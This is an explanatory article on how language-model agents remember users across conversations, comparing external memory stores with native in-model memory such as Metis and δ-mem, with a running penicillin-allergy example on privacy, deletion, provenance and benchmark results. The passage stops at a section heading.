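# Native memory and external memory in language-model agents: privacy, deletion and synchronisation

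## How language-model agents remember, and what native memory means

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a neural network that continues whatever text it receives. The program gives the model tools, such as web search or a calendar, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are the best-known agents. Agent memory is whatever lets such a program use something a user told it in an earlier conversation.

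Nearly all agents in public use have *external memory*, in which software outside the model keeps records of past interactions and adds some of them to the model's input when they look relevant. Research systems from 2026, including Metis, use *native memory*, in which past interactions change something in the model's own computation. The choice affects who might see a remembered fact, what data-protection law requires of the company holding it, whether anyone can delete it, and whether it stays the same across a user's devices and across model versions.

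### Why a model starts every conversation with nothing

A model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training sets and the provider then freezes. To answer a message, the provider's software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the weights, which yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. No part of this procedure writes anything to the weights. In symbols:

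reply = *f*(θ, prompt)

where θ stands for the weights. Every user of a given model shares the same θ, so anything particular to one user has to come in through the prompt or it has no influence on the reply at all. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of the field, call models of this kind stateless generators. A chat that follows its own thread is no exception, because the app sends the conversation so far along with each new message. In a new chat the thread is gone.

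The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, which providers measure in tokens. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares the window to human working memory, since the model can use anything inside it directly but its capacity is limited. Context windows have become larger, and Google's Gemini 3 had one of one million tokens. But a typical user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by several orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of its personalisation system.

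A larger window would not fully solve the problem. The computation needed for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the prompt's length. Models also recall material from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material from its beginning or end. Du cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on one another across several sessions, in which task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when a long context alone replaced an active memory system. MemoryArena's tasks need memory by design, so the gap in everyday chat is probably smaller. Still, the result suggests that agents need a way to select what goes into the window, however large it is.

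### The external pipeline, step by step

Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant to help her pack for a trip and mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. In September she opens a new chat and asks whether she can drink wine with the amoxicillin her dentist has prescribed. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so the allergy she mentioned in March matters much more than her question about wine. In a typical external memory, five things have to happen for that earlier remark to reach the model.

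1. Extraction. During the March chat or soon after it, the software gives the transcript to a language model with an instruction to list the facts worth keeping. One line of the output reads "User is allergic to penicillin." Most of the packing advice goes no further.
2. Embedding. A second, smaller model converts that line into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
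3. Storage. The software saves the embedding in a vector store, a database that finds records by the similarity of their embeddings. Beside it go the sentence itself, the user's account number, the date and usually a pointer to the original chat. A careful system first checks whether the new fact repeats or contradicts an old one.
4. Retrieval. When the September question arrives, the software embeds it too and looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, cos(*q*, *m*) = *q*·*m* / (|*q*||*m*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The store returns the top few records, say five.
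5. Insertion. The software copies the text of those records into the prompt, above the user's question. The model processes them like any other text. The embeddings themselves served only for the search and never reach it.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same cycle as three functions. Formation turns raw interaction into candidate memories, evolution merges them into the existing store or discards them, and retrieval takes the store and the current situation and returns a signal *m*. The agent then acts on what it observes, its task and *m*, so the store affects its behaviour only through *m*. Even if a database has held the allergy for years, the record has no effect when retrieval fails to return it.

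Retrieval can fail in this way because the record most similar to a question is not always the most useful. Du's example is a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. In the amoxicillin case, a stored note that the user likes Rioja could score higher than the allergy. To reduce such failures, engineers can have a model rewrite the question before the search, send several queries and merge the results, or add keyword matching and filters on date and type. Some systems keep facts in ordinary database tables or in a graph of people, things and relations, which can answer questions that similarity search cannot. Du writes that in medical triage a missed allergy record could be life-threatening, so designers should give up some efficiency for faithful recall.

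### Files, searchable history and context engineering

Two other forms of external memory need no vector store of extracted facts. One is the memory file, a short text document about the user that the model can read, and often edit, through a tool. If the file is short enough, the software can put all of it into every prompt, so retrieval cannot miss anything. The user can also open the file and check it. But keeping the file short requires regular condensing, and each round drops details that came up rarely, a problem Du calls *summarisation drift*. In his illustration, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and summarises them on a rolling basis. By the end of a week the history has gone through at least three rounds of condensing, and an important instruction given once on the first day may well have disappeared. This is a worked example, not a measurement, though Du says it mirrors problems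 people have reported with deployed assistants. A penicillin allergy is the sort of fact most at risk, because a user mentions it once and then has no reason to bring it up again until it matters.

The other form is searchable chat history. The provider keeps the transcripts, as it probably did already, and gives the model a tool for searching them. Nothing is lost at the time of writing, because nobody has to decide in advance what will be useful. The difficulty is all in the search. Du advises combining the approaches for long-running agents and keeping the raw records behind the summaries. That makes sense for accuracy, but it has a privacy drawback, since the same fact is then stored several times.

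*Context engineering* means deciding what goes into the prompt at each step, including retrieved memories, the system's standing instructions, tool outputs and recent messages, as well as their order and length. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from memory by time span: context engineering manages a scarce resource for the current step, while memory persists and changes between tasks. In practice, the same software does both. Google calls its version "context packing". When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches their email for the booking and flight times, looks up past restaurant reservations and saved places, and fits a selection of this information into the model's context window. According to Venkatachary, the system combines tool calls for specific details with retrieval by embedding.

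### Where the allergy is by September

By the time the user asks about amoxicillin, her remark from March is stored in many places. Everything in the table below the transcript is a *derived copy*, meaning software produced it from an earlier record.

| Where | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The March conversation, word for word |
| Extracted fact | "User is allergic to penicillin" |
| Embedding | The list of numbers computed from that sentence |
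| Summary | A line in an overview of many chats, which software rewrites from time to time |
| Profile | An entry under health or preferences, perhaps reworded as "avoid penicillin-type antibiotics" |
| Cache | A recent prompt containing the fact, or the intermediate numbers the model computed from that prompt, kept for a while to save work |
| Backup | Everything above, as it stood on the day of the backup |

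The same fact may also be stored elsewhere, such as in server logs. If the user has connected her email account, a message from her pharmacy may contain it independently. To find all the copies, a provider needs *lineage*, a record of which stored items came from which earlier ones. Lineage is hard to keep when a summary draws on two hundred chats.

ChatGPT can hold the same fact in several places. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a saved fact should delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first shared it, then check the memory summary, other regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of a saved memory for up to 30 days after the user deletes it.

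### Native memory and its three forms

External memory changes only the prompt in the formula: reply = *f*(θ, prompt + retrieved text). With native memory, the allergy influences the answer to the September question even if the prompt contains nothing about it. This can happen in three ways.

- A change to the shared weights. The provider trains the model further on the user's conversations, and θ becomes a new θ′. The September reply is *f*(θ′, prompt), and so is every other user's reply.
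- A per-user adapter. The provider leaves the pretrained model, or *backbone*, frozen and trains a small set of extra weights Δ for this one user, commonly by a method called LoRA. Her replies come from *f*(θ + Δ, prompt). Another user's replies use another Δ.
- A per-user memory state. No weights change after training at all. The model has an additional input, a fixed-size block of numbers *S*, and a learned rule that updates *S* as the user talks. Her replies come from *f*(θ, *S*, prompt). Since *S* never grows, new information has to share space with old.

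For privacy, the important difference is between shared weights and the other two forms. Training on the March chat slightly adjusts many weights, and training on a stranger's chat about his debts adjusts many of the same ones, so no part of θ′ belongs to the user with the allergy. She cannot take the changes from her chat with her, the provider cannot switch them off for other people, and the model processes a stranger's prompt with weights that her conversation helped to set. An adapter or a memory state can be a separate file under her account, which the provider can load only for her requests and discard entirely when she leaves.

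This separation holds only if the serving software loads the right file for each person and nobody uses the files to train anything shared. It also applies only between users. Within one user's adapter or state, her allergy is spread across numbers that also encode her job and her taste in wine, so removing that one fact is harder than removing everything stored about her.

Published taxonomies classify memory a little differently. Hu and colleagues distinguish *token-level*, *parametric* and *latent* memory. Token-level memory corresponds to external memory as defined here, parametric memory to shared weights and adapters, and latent memory roughly to the memory state. They sort memories by what they consist of, which is sensible for engineering but puts a per-user adapter in the same class as a change to everyone's weights.

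Han and colleagues sort memory into only two classes, inside or outside the model, and rate each on governance. They give external stores the best rating for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and internal memory the worst for auditability and deletion. These ratings are a survey's judgement, not experimental results. The internal class also ranges from temporary caches to permanent edits of the weights, so its rating is weak evidence of how a separate per-user state would do.

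Caches are a borderline case. Han and colleagues count the stored intermediate numbers of a prompt as internal memory, which is physically right because only the model can use them. But a provider can delete the cache and recompute it from the text. For deletion and consistency, it therefore behaves like a copy derived from an external record, and it is classified that way in the table above. An adapter or memory state, by contrast, may be the only record of the conversations that produced it if the provider has not kept them.

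### What the main assistants use in late 2026

The four large consumer assistants all rely on external memory, as far as their makers' documentation shows. They differ in how much they extract and what they extract by default.

ChatGPT's memory has moved from a list of saved facts towards a continuously rewritten summary. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, the original feature of April 2024 saved individual facts during a chat, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that selects what to keep from past chats without the user asking. The 2026 version relies on this process much more heavily. It also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Each rewrite has to distinguish correctly between temporary facts, such as a trip, and lasting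 ones, such as an allergy. OpenAI calls the result a "memory state", by which it means the synthesised memories, which users can review through a summary, rather than a learned block of numbers like *S* above.

ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can inspect a memory summary, but it is incomplete by design, and OpenAI warns that it may omit details ChatGPT can still use.

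Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. It is on by default for individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude adds to these files during the chat, while an older version, still in use at a few organisations, rewrites a summary every 24 hours. Paying users can also have Claude use retrieval to search their past chats, and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call.

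The penicillin example turns out differently here because Claude does not save health topics to memory unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects. In a very similar example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude takes a gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes if the setting is on. With the setting off, the March remark stays in the transcript, where a search in September might or might not find it. This default protects users who would rather not have a health file, but it disadvantages those who assumed that Claude had saved the information.

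Gemini combines past chats, the user's standing instructions and, with permission, data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google offers this as a beta in most countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Users can also tell Gemini to save a particular fact. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car".

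Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on 10 November that Google has begun to give Gemini users a single place to see what the system has inferred about them. The summary sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users correct or remove them and view the history of changes. Officially it is for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad in a web browser, though missing from the mobile app.

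Microsoft's Copilot follows a similar pattern. The consumer version saves what Microsoft calls key details and preferences from conversations, and users can delete these individually or all at once. Microsoft tells administrators that in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, a saved memory stays until the user deletes it, even if the user has already deleted the chat it came from. Claude and ChatGPT handle this the same way.

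None of these features trains the model. When the user mentions her allergy in March, the model's weights don't change, and the same weights are used to answer her in September unless the provider has switched to a new model. Ordinary chats can affect the shared weights only when a provider collects conversations from many users and trains a later model on them.

Separate settings and policies govern whether chats and remembered information are used for training. OpenAI may use both from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves "Improve the model for everyone" on, but by default it does not train on data from business workspaces. Microsoft also lets Copilot users opt out of training separately from memory. Turning off memory in either company's product therefore does not opt a user out of training.

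According to Venkatachary, Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Google does train on prompts, responses, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that the system used to answer the prompts. On that wording, the training data would exclude an email from a pharmacy but could include a sentence that Gemini took from it to answer a question about amoxicillin.

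## The case for keeping memory outside the model

Defenders of external memory argue mainly that it gives people more control. If the penicillin allergy is a line of text in a database, someone can find the line, correct it, check where it came from, decide which programs may use it, and delete it without touching the line about Rioja. Weights don't allow comparable control. Du points out that it is hard to say exactly where in the weights a user's birthday is. He adds that facts are hard to remove from weights, because unlearning is still immature, and expensive to add, because each new one requires more training. He thinks this is why most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

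According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, model weights have no equivalent of a database's tombstones. A tombstone is a marker that a database can leave when it deletes a record, so that software can find and remove the other copies. Weights also have no audit trail, so an engineer who notices odd behaviour after an update cannot trace it to the conversation that caused it.

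A memory stored as text can be traced to its source. For example, if a transcript mentions a rash after antibiotics, the extraction model might record "allergic to penicillin". That guess deserves less trust than the same words from the user herself. A pointer to the source lets the software or the user check whether she said it or the model inferred it. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), the commercial memory products Mem0, Letta, Supermemory and Zep all now offer source attribution. *MoM* (2026) proposes building the whole memory on a provenance ledger, which the system uses to work out what is currently true.

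Access rules are also easier to enforce, because ordinary software stands between the store and the model. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose memory several people share, includes a setup in which retrieval considers who is asking and what the access policy allows. If the software withholds a record, the model cannot reveal it, however the request is worded. But the rule protects only that copy, and the same fact may still reach the model through a summary.

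Finally, a provider can replace the model and keep the memory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested this by running six memory setups with four language models. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. MemOS was the best memory system with all four models, scoring 32.2, 41.2, 38.6 and 41.2, and the ranking of the others hardly changed. The embeddings are less portable than the text. A provider that changes the embedding model has to recompute them all, and Du warns that the effect on retrieval is unpredictable.

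### What a governed record contains

A sentence stored without metadata in a vector store supports few of these controls. Ding and colleagues describe a memory record with eight fields. Most memory systems explicitly represent only one of them, the remembered content. The other seven cover permission, scope, whether the record may change, provenance, links to the decisions it influenced, type and time. Du's list of privacy requirements adds retention policies and access limits for each user. Together, the two lists suggest a record like the following for the penicillin fact, with invented details.

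| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | User is allergic to penicillin |
| Owner | The user's account |
| Source | Her own statement, in a chat on 12 March |
| Permission | She turned on memory for health topics on 2 March |
| Purpose | Questions about health and medicines; no use for shopping or advertising |
| Time | Recorded 12 March; no known end date |
| Retention limit | Ask her to confirm after two years; delete if she closes the account |
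| Sensitivity | Health data |
| Changes | Only she can correct it, and the old version stays in the history |
| Type | Evidence for answers; no authority to act, for example by cancelling a prescription |
| Lineage | Made from the March transcript; source of one embedding, one summary line and one profile entry |
| Uses | Answer about amoxicillin, 9 September |

Each field lets software run a check. When the September question arrives, the retrieval step confirms that it comes from the same account and concerns medicine. It returns nothing to a shopping tool that requests gift ideas. If an October allergy test comes back negative, software can follow the lineage to the profile entry that still lists penicillin-type antibiotics as drugs to avoid, and use the list of uses to find the September answer.

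Ding and colleagues also propose five rules for any operation on such records. A record may influence an action only while the permission behind it is in force, so the agent must stop using the allergy record if the user turns health memory off. No operation may quietly widen a record's scope, which rules out a summary that mixes health notes into a shopping profile. Deleting a record must also delete every copy derived from it. A condensed record must keep enough of its source for someone to verify it later, and every action must keep a link to the records that influenced it.

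### Is this just a database?

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, say that agent memory needs more than the routine database design that much of the table resembles. Databases create, read, update and delete individual records, but whether a memory is correct depends on how the whole collection changes over time. In their example, a project deadline moves from 15 March to 20 April. An append-only store holds both dates and may return the wrong one. When it later runs short of space, it discards the oldest entries first, so it loses the deadline but keeps a newer note about lunch preferences.

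Their prototype, MemState, groups facts by topic and gives each field a history:

*H* = ⟨(*v*₁, *t*₁, *π*₁), …, (*v*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *π*ₖ)⟩

where *v* is a value, *t* its time and *π* its provenance. A normal query returns only the latest value, *v*ₖ. After a negative allergy test, the software would add a second entry and keep the first with its source. MemState also links topics whose contents depend on one another, so the change would flag the advice about antibiotics for revision.

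MemState forgets gradually, using a salience score for each field that rises when a query uses the field and decays otherwise. As the score falls, the system compresses the field's history, then hides the field, and finally archives the topic. A drug allergy that no query used for years would fade unless someone wrote a policy to exempt it. Archiving also doesn't erase data, because archived material remains recoverable. Orogat and Mansour acknowledge that erasure is harder in their design than in an ordinary database, because deleted data leaves traces in provenance chains and salience scores. They present MemState as a feasibility sketch and list a comparison with Mem0 and Zep as future work.

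### How well external memory performs

Good records are of limited use if the agent answers badly. Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems with two simple baselines on 11 datasets in five groups of tasks. One baseline put the history into the prompt, and the other ran a plain similarity search over it.

No system did best on every test. Zep, which stores dated facts in a graph, did best on LongMemEval, whose questions draw on facts from many sessions. A language model judge accepted 48.0% of Zep's answers. MemOS had the most exact matches on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, but the rate was only 11.5%. On a test of database operations, the long-context baseline had the most exact matches, while MemoChat, which files conversations by topic, completed the most tasks.

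The differences were large on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. Zep's replies contained the correct answer 44.4% of the time, against 20.0% for each baseline, one of which was plain similarity search. But five of the 11 memory systems tested scored below the baselines, including Mem0 at 15.6%.

Zep also needs a lot of processing time to reach its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues added the time spent building the memory to the time spent on queries and averaged the total over the queries. Zep took 155.1 seconds per query and Cognee, another graph system, took 116.5, and both scored above 84 on a combined quality scale. MemoryOS scored 82.0 and took 28.6 seconds, while LightMem scored 48.3 and took 3.67 seconds. Users would not necessarily wait that long, since much of the building can happen in the background, but somebody still has to pay for the computation.

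Two of the paper's authors work for MemTensor and also co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, so MemOS's good results call for some caution. *Memory Tax* (October 2026), a study of whether agent memory is worth the resources it uses, lists mostly negative score differences for both MemOS and SimpleMem, another of the 12 systems.

### When the question and the fact share no words

Some failures occur because the search misses a relevant note. If a user asks, "Can I drink wine with the amoxicillin my dentist prescribed?", a keyword search would miss the note "User is allergic to penicillin" because the two have no useful word in common. An embedding search can find the note, because amoxicillin and penicillin occur in similar texts, but it may still rank a note about Rioja higher. If the user asks only whether she can take what the dentist gave her, the search doesn't even have the drug's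 name to work with.

Du describes this as the difference between finding what resembles a question and finding what caused the situation behind it. He suggests that agents link each record to the earlier event that led to it and follow those links during a search. He says such retrieval remains largely unexplored.

Zhou and colleagues measured retrieval separately from answering, using LoCoMo questions for which the supporting passage is known. SimpleMem ranked the right evidence first most often, for 39.0% of questions. A-MEM, which links related notes, had the evidence in its top ten results for 85.9%, missing it for about one question in seven. The F1 score of plain similarity search fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence moved further back in the conversation.

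Having a model plan the search before running it raised SimpleMem's recall from 86.4% to 90.6%, but asking it to reflect on the plan as well lowered recall to 88.6%. In a separate test, giving keywords more weight in A-MEM reduced recall from 49.9% to 44.3%, as one would expect if the question and the evidence often use different words.

An agent may be able to recall a fact and still not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent knows a stored preference and whether it acts on that preference. In one example, the agent remembers that the user has a pollen allergy but ignores the allergy when planning a spring outing. Du also observes that agents sometimes disregard retrieved records, and that external memory can feel "bolted on".

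### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Many systems use a language model to condense their stored memories and revise them as new material arrives. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this can damage a memory even when all the material going into it is correct.

Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, which suggests that the repeated updating caused the drop. In a larger version with 33 puzzles and ten repeat runs, average accuracy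 fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it.

More capable models had the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete its own memory over 400 steps.

| Model | Without memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. Stronger models released since then may do better. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory frameworks, including Mem0 and Letta, and each fell from its peak in at least one setting.

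One experiment varied the update step while keeping the incoming material the same, to find which part of the process harms performance. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when it could add entries but not edit old ones, and 64.0% when it could also delete entries. It scored 70.0% when it added entries without seeing the earlier ones. The highest score, 76.6%, came from keeping the raw records and writing no lessons.

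These memories held lessons about how to do tasks, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to facts about a person. A fact such as "User is allergic to penicillin" is short and needs little interpretation. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar result with conversations. LightMem scored 38.9 on LoCoMo when it stored the user's messages word for word, and 15.6 when it stored summaries. ChatGPT's continuously revised memory is broadly similar to the systems in these studies, but neither study tested it.

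### Can readable faults be repaired?

A defender of external memory can reply that all of these are engineering faults, which engineers can find and fix because the store is readable. Some evidence supports this. In a shopping task, Zhang and colleagues found one entry that led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the item, and the success rate rose after they deleted it. A bad lesson spread across a model's weights would be much harder to find and remove.

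*MemTrace* (2026) is a benchmark that helps with this kind of diagnosis by attributing wrong answers to particular failures, which a single accuracy score can conceal. Du recommends logging every memory operation and replaying failed conversations with altered records. He reports that some teams learn most from a "memory diff", which shows what changed in the store between two turns.

This reply is more persuasive about what engineers could do than about what they have done. Du says that many memory failures are silent, because a bad choice of record produces a slightly worse answer and no error message, and that few current systems keep the detailed logs needed to diagnose them. The user who asks about wine and gets a sensible answer has no reason to suspect that the software missed her allergy. A vector store also does not supply the controls by itself. Ding and colleagues point out that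 an embedding does not indicate who may read a record, when it expires or what it replaced, and that deleting the record leaves summaries and cached prompts in place.

The survey's count of the research suggests that this gap is widespread. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 88 deal with auditing, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback, which means reversing decisions that a bad record caused. A work can count under several headings. None of the 435 reports how often a system recovered from corrupted memory or what resources recovery required. Permission ("authority" in the survey) is the rarest of the six properties tracked, at 72 works.

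A count of papers is an imperfect measure of what products can do, and the survey is not meant to be complete. But the true imbalance is probably larger, because most of the survey's search rounds deliberately looked for work on governance. The imbalance is shrinking, as the share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Ding and colleagues say that governance matters when a system both keeps information and lets it affect something important. An assistant that remembers a drug allergy and answers questions about medicines does both, even if it has only one user. For short-lived state, the researchers accept the objection that neglecting governance is sensible, because most of what an agent stores is disposable and a single user who trusts her assistant may not need elaborate permissions.

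## The case for moving memory into the model

Most of the failures described so far occur when information passes between the external store and the model, and better searches and prompts might fix them. But the researchers who built Metis, from the company MemTensor and four universities in China and Singapore, think the problem is that the two are separate. *Metis*, published in July 2026, proposes making memory a capability of the model, as reasoning and image understanding already are. MemTensor also has links to MemOS, an external memory system, so it has an interest in both approaches.

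### The argument against retrieval

The researchers have three objections to external memory, according to *Metis*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter State of AI. One is that engineers train the retriever and the language model separately, the retriever to match similar texts and the model to continue text well. Neither goal is the same as finding the note about penicillin when a user asks about amoxicillin.

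Another objection to external memory is that retrieval blocks gradients. Neural networks are trained using gradients, which measure how a small change to each adjustable number would alter the error in the output. A gradient is useful only if such changes affect the output, and in a search that returns the top five records, they usually don't. If the penicillin allergy note ranks sixth, a slightly better score usually leaves it sixth, so the answer stays the same and the gradient is zero. A wrong answer about amoxicillin therefore can't directly train the retriever to rank the allergy higher.

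The remaining objection is that the search and the extra prompt text delay the first word of every reply. *MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own memory design with a retrieval pipeline in which a model first rewrites the question. The *MemOnce* design took 64.2 milliseconds to find and load its memories, while the pipeline took 17 times as long, or about 1.1 seconds. Users would notice a delay of a second, though a plain similarity search would avoid the rewriting step.

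The Metis researchers also object that the computation required grows with the length of the history. This is true of an agent that puts the whole history into each prompt, but much less so of retrieval, which adds five records to the prompt however many the store holds. Finding the right user's records needn't become slower either. *RedMem-Store* (2026) describes a storage engine for the memories of 400 million users that can locate any user with a single search in working memory and at most one further read, regardless of the number of users.

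Engram, a start-up that sells memory for companies' AI systems, has a related complaint about cost. According to *Engram* (2026), a post by Kleiner Perkins, one of the start-up's investors, models reread the same documents on every query, and the numbers a model computes while reading a 70,000-word contract can take up more than 100 gigabytes. The amount depends heavily on the model. Nie and colleagues measured somewhat over 32 gigabytes for a million tokens in a model with 4 billion parameters. At that rate, the contract would take up about 3 gigabytes. Providers can also cache these numbers between queries instead of computing them again.

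Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, regard memory and continual learning as one problem. Continual learning means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills after its initial training. If they are right, a searchable archive solves only part of the problem, because an assistant that has handled a firm's contracts for a year should also have become better at contracts. Remembering facts and improving skills may still call for different designs, because a skill can be approximate and is more useful when it applies widely, while a record of someone's drug allergy must stay exact and concerns only that person.

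### Fast weights and the delta rule

Metis uses an idea that State of AI traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. One network, whose weights change slowly through training, learns to write to a second set of weights, called fast weights, that change quickly during use. The simplest version is a matrix *S* that stores pairs of a key *k* and a value *v*, both lists of numbers. The key represents what a fact is about, such as drug allergies, and the value represents its content, such as penicillin. To look up a fact, the software multiplies the matrix by the key, which gives *Sk*.

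To store a fact, many recent systems use the delta rule. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *δ-mem*, write it as

*S*_new = *S* + *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ

The part in brackets is the difference between the value to be stored and the value the matrix currently returns for that key. The number *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error the write corrects.

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, that the key for "drug allergies" is (1, 0), and that *β* is 1. In March the user mentions a penicillin allergy, and "penicillin" has the value (3, 1). In October an allergy test comes back negative, so the new value is "none", which is (1, 4). Later the user says she is allergic to nuts. The key for this fact, "food allergies", is (0.6, 0.8), and its value is (2.6, 0.4).

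| Write | Rows of the matrix afterwards | Lookup for "drug allergies" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Drug allergies: penicillin | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Drug allergies: none | (1, 0) and (4, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Food allergies: nuts | (2.2, 1.6) and (2.8, −1.6) | (2.2, 2.8) |

The October write replaces the March one. The error is (1, 4) − (3, 1) = (−2, 3), and adding it to the old value gives the new one. If the software had added the new pair to the old one instead, the lookup would return (4, 5), which represents neither "penicillin" nor "none".

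After the write about nuts, a lookup for food allergies correctly returns (2.6, 0.4), but the lookup for drug allergies has moved from (1, 4) to (2.2, 2.8), which is almost as close to "penicillin" as to "none". This interference happens because the two keys overlap. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a matrix with *d* columns has room for only *d* of them. Real systems use larger matrices and can be trained to keep unrelated keys apart, but similar facts about one person will still tend to have similar keys.

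Most current designs also multiply the old matrix by a number *λ* slightly below 1 at each write, so that old contents fade to make room for new ones. δ-mem sets *λ* to 1 − *β*. If *β* were 0.01 at every write, a memory that no later write touched would fall to about 37% of its original strength after 100 writes.

Lei and colleagues point out that the delta rule is itself a small piece of training, because it takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|*Sk* − *v*|². This step is simple enough that its formula can be worked out in advance. When researchers call such a memory gradient-free, they mean that updating it needs no backpropagation, the compute-intensive backward pass through the whole network.

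### Inside a Metis block

The Metis team added a memory block to each full-attention layer of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models. Each block has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part contains a fixed-size matrix like *S* above and a vector that keeps the scale of lookups stable. Both start at zero and change as the user talks. The slow part contains weights that stay fixed after training and determine what goes into the matrix and how the model uses it.

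When the user mentions her allergy in March, the model processes the message as usual, producing a list of numbers called a hidden state for every token in each layer. The block scores these hidden states for importance and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. If training has worked, "allergic" and "penicillin" score higher than "by the way". The block then converts the hidden states it kept into keys and values and writes them to the matrix with a gated form of the delta rule.

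In September the block computes a separate memory query from the hidden states of the amoxicillin question, uses it to read from the matrix, and mixes the result with the output of ordinary attention. This is mathematically equivalent to attention over a "virtual memory prefix", as if a compressed version of the March chat came before the question but used no tokens. Memory reads, memory writes and ordinary attention can run in parallel within a layer.

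All the trained weights stay frozen, so Metis fits the formula *f*(θ, *S*, prompt), where θ includes the slow part of the blocks. The backbone stays frozen even while the developers train the memory. The released code clears the state at the start of each independent session. A company that wanted the memory of the allergy to last from March to September would need to save the user's state after each chat and load it before the next.

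### Earlier and smaller designs

Earlier models also stored memory internally. MemoryLLM (2024) has a fixed-size pool of hidden vectors in its layers, and new text replaces some of the old vectors. Its successor, M+ (2025), adds a long-term pool and trains retrievers in the layers to search it. Titans (2025) uses a small neural network as its memory and trains it during use. Surprising input causes larger updates, and a decay term weakens older contents. Nie and colleagues left Titans out of one comparison because its official code isn't public and their own version trained unstably.

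Updating a memory by backpropagation takes more computation than a forward pass and can damage what is already there. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, compared gradient updates with a forward-only method of writing to a memory table inside a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After a second write, the forward-only method had kept all 16 earlier facts, while gradient updates had kept between two and four. But the forward-only method worked only when questions had the same form as in training, and with a paraphrased question the model did no better than with an empty memory. Although the prototype was very small, this result is a reason for caution about whether native memory will connect amoxicillin with penicillin more reliably than a search does.

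δ-mem, published two months before Metis, also combines a frozen backbone with a delta-rule matrix, but its matrix is tiny at 8 × 8. Even with one matrix in each of the backbone's 36 layers, the whole memory would be 2,304 numbers. What δ-mem reads from this state slightly changes which parts of the prompt the model attends to, and also the result of that attention. The simplest versions add 4.87 million trainable parameters, about 0.12% of the backbone, according to declare-lab's *δ-mem* (2026), the research group's own explainer.

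δ-mem raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 46.79 to 51.66 over several benchmarks. On LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations, the best version raised the score from 40.79 to 49.12. But in those tests the conversation was still in the model's prompt. When Lei and colleagues removed the text and left only the state, the LoCoMo score was 8.05, compared with 3.49 for a model with no memory at all. δ-mem therefore seems to help a model use a history that is in its prompt, but is a poor substitute for that history.

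### Training Metis, and its results without the original text

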